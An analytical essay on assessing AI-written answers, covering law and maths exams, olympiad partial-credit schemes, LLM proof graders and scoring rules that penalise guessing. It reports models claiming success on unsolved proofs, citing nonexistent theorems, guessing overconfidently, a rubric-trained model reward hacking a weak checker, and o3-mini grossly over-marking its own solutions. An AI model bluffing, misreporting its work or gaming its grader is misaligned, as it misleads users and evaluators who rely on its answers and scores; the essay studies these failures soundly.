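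*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating style from content. Sixteen professors wrote short answers to questions that contract law students might bring to office hours. They then compared pairs of anonymous answers, some by colleagues and some by two Google systems, and chose which they would rather give a student. Across 2,918 comparisons, the AI answers beat the human ones about 75% of the time.

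The researchers told the systems to write between 50 and 108 words, the range of most of the professors' own answers, or up to 155 when a question needed it. Within those limits, longer answers still won more often. None of the other six style features they measured, including structure, confident tone and the use of legal references, went with more wins. Answers that scored higher on a standard readability formula won less often.

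Salinas and colleagues then used these features alone to predict how often the AI answers would win, and the AI answers won more often than predicted. The professors also flagged an average of 12.06% of the human answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.53% of the AI answers. Both results suggest that the AI answers were better in substance. But the measures of style, such as counts of question marks and transition words, were crude and won't capture everything that makes an answer sound expert. The professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer, without looking anything up, and their answers might have beaten the AI answers if they had been given half an hour.

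In mathematics, a marker can check each step, so style should matter less. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) describes an experiment with eight written exams at a British university. The researchers generated several AI answers to each of 33 questions, transcribed them, and had staff mark them blind among the students' scripts. They wanted markers to judge the mathematics, so they tried to prevent detection of the AI answers rather than test it. Transcription removes the perfect typesetting that might impress a marker or make her suspicious, but it keeps the wording, including any false steps that are stated confidently.

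Confident wording made grading harder in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025). The experimenters lightly edited solutions by a GPT model to resemble students' work. All but one of the graders said they could not tell which solutions were AI-written, even after learning the answer. They also named "misleading claims" as a major difficulty. A student who can't justify a step often leaves a gap or writes something vague, so the grader knows where to look. The model tended to present such a step as obvious, so the grader had to check every line equally carefully.

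Some researchers have started to treat fluency as evidence of AI use. *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of how AI affects students' own reasoning, screened essays that students were supposed to write without AI and flagged 69 responses. One warning sign was prose "implausibly fluent and tightly organized" for a timed draft. Such screening may be necessary in this kind of study, but it reverses the old assumption that fluency counts in a student's favor, and it could count against students who write unusually well under pressure.

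### Two styles of correct proof

Machine answers vary in style, and some are rough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems at the 2025 olympiad and published their proofs. Google's are in polished English with neatly set formulas. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI's are in short sentences, with odd grammar and frequent remarks that a step is fine. Alexander Wei apologised for their "distinct style" when he posted them.

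Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself. One reader called OpenAI's version of a proof impenetrable. Yet graders accepted both OpenAI's proofs and Google's. IMO coordinators marked Google's, while OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each of its own until they agreed unanimously. Another reader checked both companies' proofs for three of the problems and thought they all deserved full marks, although one of OpenAI's went in circles for a long time.

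Most markers would suspect that a pupil who wrote like this was confused or had run out of time. That would have been a mistake with OpenAI's model, at least on these five problems. Davis also observed that earlier language models wrote proofs in the same smooth style whether the proofs were right or wrong. This suggests that neither clumsy nor polished writing is a reliable sign of whether a machine's proof is correct.

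The OpenAI style still has a drawback, because a marker who needs two hours to read a proof instead of twenty minutes is more likely to miss an error, or to give up and award less than the proof deserves. Under the USEMO rules, graders could take points off a correct proof for being hard to follow. By Messick's reasoning, the deduction would be fair only if the exam is meant to measure skill in explaining mathematics as well as in finding proofs.

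A pupil rarely has time to rewrite a messy proof, but a developer can have a second model do it in about a minute, probably for a few cents. Whether a published machine proof reads well depends a good deal on whether someone had it rewritten, and the rewriting can introduce errors or hide existing ones.

### Would stricter marking schemes help?

Examiners could try to solve these problems with a more detailed marking scheme. If markers may give points only for specified content, neither padding nor graceful writing raises the mark. The extreme case is a formal proof, like those AxiomProver wrote for the Putnam problems, where length and style have no influence on the result. Multiple-choice questions also avoid these problems because they have no prose to mark.

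Detailed schemes also make essay marking more consistent. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model marked a law exam using a detailed scheme, its marks had a correlation of up to 0.93 with a professor's. If two such different markers put scripts in nearly the same order, personal taste can't be playing a large part. But they could still share a bias, since their marks would correlate just as closely if both gave an extra point to every fluent script.

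A stricter test is to train a model to score well under such a scheme and see what it learns to do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical and science questions. A small model wrote answers, a second model checked them against a list of criteria, and training reinforced whatever earned points. A panel of three stronger models then checked those answers against the same criteria.

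With a weak checker, scores rose quickly, but many of the new points were undeserved. On the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. Careful marking makes a large difference, as supporters of strict schemes would expect.

The checker gave undeserved points in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted half of a two-part criterion, such as the name of a drug without the reason for using it. It gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. Tired human markers make these mistakes too. The mistakes are especially likely with a long answer that touches on everything, because it nearly always contains a passage close to what the scheme asks for.

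Even correct checking did not solve the whole problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when judging against the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when judging without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the criteria give points for including something, which encourages longer answers with many claims. Every criterion in their data carried positive points, as in the law example before the examiner introduced deductions. The judges without criteria were also language models, which have their own biases, but they preferred the original answers even though models usually favour longer ones.

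A strict marking scheme works best when examiners can specify everything that makes an answer good, as they nearly can for a proof. The quality of a legal essay or medical advice depends partly on what the writer leaves out, which is hard to describe in a list of required content. Examiners can add a word limit, deductions for false or irrelevant statements, or a separate mark for relevance. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* recommends heavier penalties for misleading claims. These changes would make machine scores easier to interpret, but they would also change the exam for people. Existing human results come from the old rules, so someone would have to re-mark a good sample of the human scripts to compare them with a machine's score under the new ones. Even then, the students would have written their answers without knowing about the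 deductions.

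## Partial credit for incomplete proofs

A marker can check a complete proof one step at a time. An incomplete proof is harder to mark because she has to judge how far the pupil got and how much of the problem was left. Olympiad examiners make most of these judgments in advance, based on their experience of where pupils get stuck.

### How examiners write a marking scheme

Evan Chen's *Guidance for problem captains* (2025) describes how markers decide partial credit at the USEMO, the contest he runs. The person in charge of each problem tries to solve it, then reads the official solutions and, if possible, some pupils' scripts. For each route to a solution, she lists the main milestones, the special cases pupils may try, and the slips she expects in otherwise complete proofs. She agrees with the other markers on what each item is worth, then tests the scheme on a few random scripts.

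A 2021 problem was to find every whole number n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. (One is 6, since 63 has six divisors.) Chen's scheme gives 7 points for a complete proof, nothing for a correct list of answers without a proof, and partial credit along two routes. The first route splits 2ⁿ − 1 into factors. A pupil earns 2 points for proving that one of the factors must be a square, or 3 for also proving that the largest odd factor of n is 1 or 3. The second route counts prime factors and has its own milestones worth 2 and 3 points. A pupil who makes progress on both routes gets the larger mark, not the sum.

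Awarding points for milestones works if a pupil who reaches one has usually understood the proof up to that point. Chen tries to protect that assumption by giving no points for merely naming a theorem. The pupil has to apply it and draw the right conclusion.

Strict olympiads give little credit for unfinished work. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* (2024) describes the usual scale at the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A complete solution earns 7 points, one with a tiny slip earns 6, and one with a small gap earns 5. Without a solution, a lot of progress earns 2 and some significant progress earns 1. Marks of 3 and 4 are rare. If a problem has two halves, a pupil may get 2 points for either half alone and 7 for both, which markers call "2 + 2 = 7". A pupil's total is therefore roughly seven times the number of problems she solved, plus a few points.

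Actual marks are often either full marks or zero. According to the IMO's records, the six American contestants in 2010 received 36 marks, including twenty sevens and nine zeros. One gold medallist scored 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 0.

Some schemes are more generous and add up the points for each step. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), says this has become more common at the IMO and objects that it teaches pupils to look for easy points instead of solving problems. A pupil who doesn't expect to solve the hardest problem might spend her time writing down every simple observation about it. Supporters of generous marking reply that it encourages weaker contestants. Chen partly accepts this for the easiest problems, but would rather set more easy problems.

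His objection is stronger when a machine takes the exam. A pupil who collects easy points loses time that she could have spent on another problem, but a machine can collect them using almost no time or other resources, just as it can produce the long list of legal issues described in the previous section.

### Two ways to score 21

Suppose two contestants, Ana and Ben, each score 21 out of 42. Ana's marks are 7, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and Ben's are 7, 7, 7, 0, 0 and 0.

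Ben solved three problems and Ana two, so Ben is the better choice for anyone who needs finished proofs. A coach might be just as interested in Ana, who got a long way into a third problem and started two others. With another hour she might have overtaken him. Their tie depends on how generously the scheme rewards unfinished solutions. If the markers had allowed at most 2 points for each one, Ana would have scored 19 and lost to Ben.

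The total also doesn't show what Ben wrote on the three problems he failed. He might have left them blank, or handed in three long, confident and false proofs. He gets zero for them either way, since olympiads don't normally give negative marks for wrong answers. But anyone relying on his work would want to know which he did.

Ana's 4 is harder to interpret if she is a machine. A pupil with half a proof has often run out of time, so we naturally ask what she would have done with more. A model may have had plenty of computation left when it stopped. It may also have written a proof that looks complete but has a fatal error in the middle, and earned its 4 points for the parts before the error.

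Developers often run a model several times and report the average, which adds another ambiguity. A model that averages 3.5 out of 7 on a problem could be earning half credit every time, or writing a perfect proof half the time and scoring zero otherwise. A user who can recognise a correct proof would much prefer the second kind of model, because she can run it until it produces one.

### "Proof or Bluff"

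In early 2025, the best language models scored about as well as top human contestants on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a USAMO qualifying round in which only the final numerical answers count. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs, using that year's USAMO, which has six problems worth 7 points each. Testing began within hours of the problems' publication.

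Eleven models attempted every problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The prompt included a warning that they would lose marks for skipping important steps. Four former members of national olympiad teams, or finalists for them, marked the solutions, with two judging each one independently. They did not know which model had written each solution, although the answers from five models added later were not fully anonymous.

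The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the researchers reconstructed them from solutions posted on a mathematics forum. In Problem 1, contestants had to prove that for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed a given number. The scheme gave 1 point for a formula for the digits, 3 for rearranging it into a form easy to bound, 2 for the bound, and 1 for showing how large n must be. The markers could still give credit for approaches that didn't fit the scheme.

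The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 (about 25%), o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored under 5%. The four best models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest on the exam.

The averages show the ambiguity described above. On Problem 1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had close averages, at 2.0 and 1.5 points. One perfect proof accounted for 7 of the 8 points Grok 3 earned across its four attempts, while Flash Thinking earned its 6 points without a perfect proof.

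Petrov and colleagues observed that people usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models' answers almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3's answer stated that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't solve a problem, its answers often cited theorems that don't appear to exist, including in all four attempts at Problem 6.

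The most frequent errors were faulty or unjustified steps, and o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial". Models also asserted that a pattern always held after checking a few small cases. This can work well in a contest that checks only the answer, but it earns no credit under a scheme like Chen's.

Petrov and colleagues suspected that training on final answers caused some of this behaviour. Developers had often trained models to put their final answer in a box so that software could find it. Problem 5 asked for all whole numbers k that satisfy a condition. The model QwQ correctly found that every even number does, but its reasoning then led it to box only the number 2.

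AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO four months after these results, and perfect scores followed in 2026. The paper's conclusion that language models were far from rigorous olympiad reasoning was fair in the spring of 2025 but out of date by that summer. A perfect score of 42 involves no partial credit, but marking remains difficult for any model that falls short of it, including cheaper models and the best models on harder problems. Neither a correct final answer nor a model's statement that it has finished shows that it has produced a proof.

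### Marking proofs as right or wrong

One way to avoid these difficulties is to give no partial credit. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had thirteen expert judges label 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The proofs cover 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads, and come from six models. Judges could skip a proof they found too convoluted, or mark their verdict as uncertain. They labeled 43% of the proofs correct.

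Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. The true error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, and an error subtle enough to fool one judge is more likely than usual to fool the other.

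Right-or-wrong labels are enough to compare final answers with proofs. Researchers took problems from contests that check only the answer and had judges read the reasoning behind correct answers. When they also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost nearly 30%. Two models with similar scores on an answer-only contest could therefore differ considerably in how often their reasoning is valid.

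The labels also suit automated grading. GPT-5 judged the proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as a human judge. But under these labels, Ana's 4-point attempt counts the same as a blank page. Ben would beat her by three problems to two, and the result wouldn't show that she had nearly solved a third problem. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving on problems it can't yet solve.

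### When software awards the points

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate partial credit too. The first results were poor. Petrov and colleagues had three models mark solutions using the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. One of them, o3-mini, gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9. It gave QwQ 23.8 points, the highest total of the eleven models, although the experts had placed QwQ joint ninth with 1.2.

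In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) studied a stronger marker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using two sets of machine-written solutions that experts had already marked. One had 90 solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist, from which the jury picks each year's paper. The other had 385 solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO. The researchers left out most of the solutions that scored zero in the second set because there were so many.

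Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini marked the 2025 solutions with an average difference of 2.32 points from the experts' marks. Giving every solution the same typical mark would have produced a smaller average error, about 1.9. Gemini still ranked the solutions in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.67, and recognised complete proofs well. Its main fault was that it marked weak solutions too high, almost never giving less than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved zero.

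The researchers then had Gemini group human solutions from a forum by approach, find the group closest to the script, split that approach into steps, and divide 7 points among the steps before marking. The average error fell to 1.26 when this marking scheme rewarded milestones. Showing Gemini a similar human solution without a scheme reduced the error only to 2.27, so most of the improvement on these scripts came from the scheme.

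In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 machine-written proofs of 145 contest problems and had five experts mark them. Their automatic marker, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, has it mark each proof five times, and takes the median. Its average error was 0.93 points, and it was within one point of the experts on 78% of proofs. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

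ProofGrader was too generous by more than one point on 10.8% of proofs, and too harsh by that much on 12.2%. The proofs it marked too generously were often laid out like the marking scheme but rested on a false claim. Some of the proofs it marked too harshly were largely or completely sound. In one, o3 used a valid coordinate method but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything that followed as unjustified. In another, DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct proof, but ProofGrader penalised it for an earlier false start, which a pupil could have crossed out, as the USEMO's rules advise.

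These scripts contain whatever mistakes the models happened to make. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. They produced 48 scripts, each damaged to bring its score down to a randomly chosen mark. The most common faults were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18), and there were also eight calculation errors.

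Two experts marked the scripts and differed by 0.62 points on average. Twenty models also marked them, using the marking scheme and the correct solution. This should have made the task easier, since a marker could find many of the faults by comparing the script with that solution. Yet GPT-5 was off by 1.51 points on average and GPT-4o by 3.10. Eighteen of the twenty models gave too many points overall, which suggests that they overlooked errors or didn't deduct enough for them.

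The researchers' main measure was quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts to which the expert gave i points and the model gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if their marks were unrelated. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the weights are squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts scored 0.76 with each other. Given the scheme, no model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when it marked each script 16 times and the researchers took its most frequent mark. Without the scheme and solution, none exceeded 0.53.

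The table gives average errors in points on the 0-to-7 scale. The scripts differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study and scripts | Marker | Without scheme or solution | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025 olympiads | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.32 | 1.26 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, IMO shortlist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.76 | 1.20 |
| Ma and colleagues, six contests | GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
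| Ospanov and colleagues, planted errors | GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Ospanov and colleagues, planted errors | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.15 | 1.38 |

When given a marking scheme, GPT-5 graded proofs with planted errors noticeably less accurately than ordinary machine proofs. This is probably because many ordinary machine proofs deserve zero marks, and Ma and colleagues found that software grades such proofs quite accurately. Planting errors to reach random target marks produces more proofs in the middle of the scale, where a grader has to weigh a proof's progress against its errors.

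Better grading procedures help. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair those defences were, spending more effort on the promising ones. This cut the average excess in Gemini 3 Pro's marks from 1.38 points to 0.34. Newer models may also grade better. The twenty models tested did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which did very well on the 2026 IMO problems in Cline's test.

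However, AI models also marked that test. They grade complete proofs fairly reliably, so the highest scores are probably about right. But the cheapest gold-medal result, a 30 just above the cutoff, must include some marks below 7, and two points too many on unfinished proofs could have turned a silver into a gold.

### Valid routes that nobody foresaw

A complete proof that takes an unfamiliar route is slower to check, but the marker only needs to confirm that each step follows. If the proof is incomplete, she also has to know whether the route leads to a solution and how much of it is left. To judge that, she must be able to finish the proof by the writer's own route. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that being able to solve the problem another way isn't enough.

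Without a marking scheme or solution, Ma and colleagues' marker gave the weakest proofs 1.7 points too many on average, but it gave the best ones 0.8 points less than it did with those materials. It may have avoided extreme marks because it couldn't tell how close each proof was to complete.

In human contests, experienced people have time to deal with unusual scripts. At the USEMO, the person in charge of each problem marks every script that doesn't fit the marking scheme, so the decisions are at least consistent. At the IMO, a country's leaders often work hard to work out how a pupil's novel approach could be completed, according to the *Contest Rules FAQs*, and then argue for it to the coordinators. A machine has no such advocate unless its developer provides one.

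Marking schemes written by software tend to follow the official solution. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write theirs, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. But for a 2024 USEMO problem, the generated scheme gave points for steps in the official proof, whereas Chen's gave points for how strong a result the pupil had proved, by any method. When the researchers replaced the schemes the experts had used with newly generated ones, o3's average marking error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20.

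RefGrader matches each answer to the closest of many human solutions, which helps more when a person has already used the same approach than when only machines use it. On the geometry problem in the 2025 USAMO, nine of the models' 44 attempts were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations without the geometric ideas that a pupil might look for. Olympiads traditionally give no points for an unfinished calculation of this kind. Chen justifies this by arguing that a pupil who sees that a calculation will be too long and drops it shouldn't score less than one who fills five pages before giving up.

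That reasoning depends on the pupils' time limit. A model can often finish a calculation too long for a sensible pupil to start, and if it makes a mistake near the end, it may get zero. The zero is correct in that there is no proof, but it is poor evidence of how close the model came to one. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.3 points on the geometry problem, which is about what three perfect solutions and one zero would give.

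## Guesses, blank answers and stated confidence

An olympiad gives zero for both a false proof and a blank page, so a contestant loses no marks by bluffing, and the models in the last section seldom reported that they could not solve a problem. Most multiple-choice exams have the same weakness, because they award marks for right answers and deduct none for wrong ones. Examiners can discourage guessing by deducting marks for errors, and the size of the deduction determines how sure a candidate should be before answering.

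### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose an exam has 100 questions with five options each, and two candidates know the same 60 answers. One leaves the other 40 questions blank and scores 60, while the other picks at random, gets about eight of them right and scores about 68. When only right answers count, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so leaving a question blank never gives a higher score than guessing.

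The classical correction for questions with k options is

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers/(k − 1).

A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so on average it earns

1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

In the example, the guesser gets 68 answers right and 32 wrong. Her corrected score is 68 − 32/4 = 60, the same as the candidate who left blanks.

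The correction cancels out only blind guessing. A candidate who can rule out one of the five options has a one in four chance of being right, and gains 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point on average by answering. That seems fair, since she knows something, but an examiner of doctors may not want to encourage answers that are wrong three times out of four.

To set a higher threshold t, the examiner can charge t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while still giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. If a candidate's chance of being right is p, then

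expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, that is, when p > t.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. By answering, a candidate who is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one who is 70% sure loses an average of 0.2. The classical correction is the same rule with a threshold of 1/k, where k is the number of answer options.

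### What a blank means

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list several exams that penalize wrong answers or used to, including earlier versions of the SAT and India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine. They note that these exams state the rule in their instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

Exams that count only right answers work tolerably well for people. If nearly everyone guesses, the ranking changes little. Some candidates run out of time and leave blanks, but with five options, they lose only about two points by leaving ten questions blank instead of guessing. Examiners can also rely on people learning caution outside exams. A graduate who guessed at a drug dose on paper will usually look it up on the ward, because she knows that treating a patient is different from sitting an exam.

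A machine rarely runs out of time on a multiple-choice exam, so a blank usually means that it declined to answer, and the reason may be unrelated to whether it could have answered correctly. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Grok-4 refused six questions whose images showed identifiable body parts, such as faces or genitals. The researchers asked again, explaining that the questions came from a licensing exam, and marked the new answers. This was sensible for a study of medical knowledge, but a student who leaves six questions blank doesn't get a second chance to answer them.

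Guessing gains a model a few extra points, but the bigger problem is that its score doesn't show whether it declined the questions it lost marks on or answered them wrongly. The same was true of Ben's three zeros in the last section.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, think that scoring only right answers also helps cause the guessing. Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out and may not learn one it has seen only once. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the rate of false answers about such facts after pretraining is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20%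 of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Suppose two models can answer the same questions correctly, and on the rest one answers "I don't know" while the other guesses. The second will score higher, so a developer who chooses data and training methods by these scores will tend to favour guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The grading instructions of the tenth, WildBench, suggest that it could score lower than an answer containing factual errors.

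In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini does better on accuracy, the usual measure. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

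The researchers then told both models to make their best guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but gained only six percentage points, which suggests that it had usually been right to decline.

They also tested a simple way of reducing errors on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives average scores per question, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point deducted for each error.

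| Model | No charge | No charge, with check | One-point charge | One-point charge, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowers every score when wrong answers are not penalized and raises every score when each wrong answer loses a point. A developer who looks only at scores without the penalty would have reason to leave the check out.

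In these runs, the models were not told about the penalty for wrong answers, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question. They suggest confidence thresholds such as 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, which the 2026 version corrects.) In their experiment, they presented the same thresholds as partial credit for declining to answer, which creates the same incentives.

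With a one-point penalty and no consistency check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question. A candidate who knew how reliable her answers were would not expect to score below zero, so this is good evidence that the models were overconfident.

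The experiment also shows how an ordinary exam can underrate a cautious machine. Claude Opus 4.5's first two scores without the check imply that it declined to answer about a third of the questions. When the researchers told it that only right answers counted and that it should guess, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Gemini 3 Pro, which had answered almost every question, stayed at 0.71.

### Objections to the argument

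These results show that the usual scoring rewards guessing. They are weaker evidence that it causes guessing, because the researchers did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and scored below an older model. Developers evidently sometimes accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors.

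Other causes are also possible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about incentives, but adds that training on human feedback can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for an explanation in the model's internal workings. These accounts are compatible with Kalai's, because training that rewards guessing could plausibly produce such an internal mechanism.

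The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalizing errors is an old practice. They propose telling the model what the penalty is, and doing this on the main benchmarks instead of adding separate honesty tests that few people look at.

A more serious difficulty is that users don't state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a mistake would lose it nine points. The model has to judge how much an error matters, and a test that states the penalty in every question doesn't measure that judgement. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They would still state the penalties, because otherwise developers would struggle to agree on the right threshold, and a model could lose marks just for misjudging the examiner's preferences.

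A highly accurate model may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, when the model didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to all the questions it didn't get right, it gave roughly 38 wrong answers per hundred questions and declined only five. Its score would be about 19 with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, and about −57 with a three-point penalty.

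### Asking for a number

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence in each answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports calibration alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, every reported accuracy was below 30% and most models had calibration errors above 70%, so their answers were usually wrong even though their stated confidence was fairly high.

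Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration alone is a poor measure of honesty. A model that invents every answer and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is always right but still states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration. Few human exams ask for confidence levels, so there is seldom a human result to compare with a model's calibration.

### Credit for agreeing with the experts

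The script concordance test, used in medical education, does test degrees of belief. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives new information. She rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the case for the treatment, typically on a scale from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). Experienced doctors answer the same questions, and the candidate earns credit in proportion to the number who chose her answer.

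For example, suppose six doctors out of ten answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. The usual scoring gives the most popular answer a full point and the others credit in proportion to how many doctors chose them, so +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth. A candidate who always sees which way the evidence points, but always overreacts to it, would get about half marks on questions like this.

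In a 2025 paper in the journal *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues used this format to compare language models with medical students and doctors. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes their benchmark of 750 questions, drawn from ten international datasets in several specialties. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors in the later years of specialist training. The models chose the extreme answers too often and treated minor details as decisive.

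Some models built to reason at length did no better. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which appears to be a preprint of the same study, found that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, though it scored higher on other medical benchmarks. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that McCoy also thought some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had increased their overconfidence. If so, scoring rules can't fully explain that overconfidence.

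Doctors who have trained together probably share a sense of what "much more likely" means, but a model may not share it. A model might revise its estimate by the right amount and still lose half a point because it calls that amount +2 where doctors would call it +1. A candidate could also gain some credit by avoiding the ends of the scale, without understanding the case any better. Asking for percentages would help separate poor judgement from an unusual use of the scale.

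Other evidence does suggest a real weakness when information is scarce. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reported in 2026 that models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but struggled at the start of a case. An ordinary exam question would tend not to reveal this weakness, because it supplies the relevant facts in a paragraph. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall scores in the study, at 78%.

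### Answers that can fail a candidate

Japan's medical licensing exam treats some errors as much worse than others. Certain options are "prohibited choices", things a doctor in Japan must not do. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai, Kasai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of removing the womb of a patient who hopes to have children when there is a good alternative.

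Japan's 2025 medical licensing exam had 400 questions and three conditions for passing, listed in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025). A candidate needed at least 160 out of 200 points on the compulsory questions and at least 221 out of 300 on the rest. Anyone who selected prohibited choices on more than three questions failed, regardless of score.

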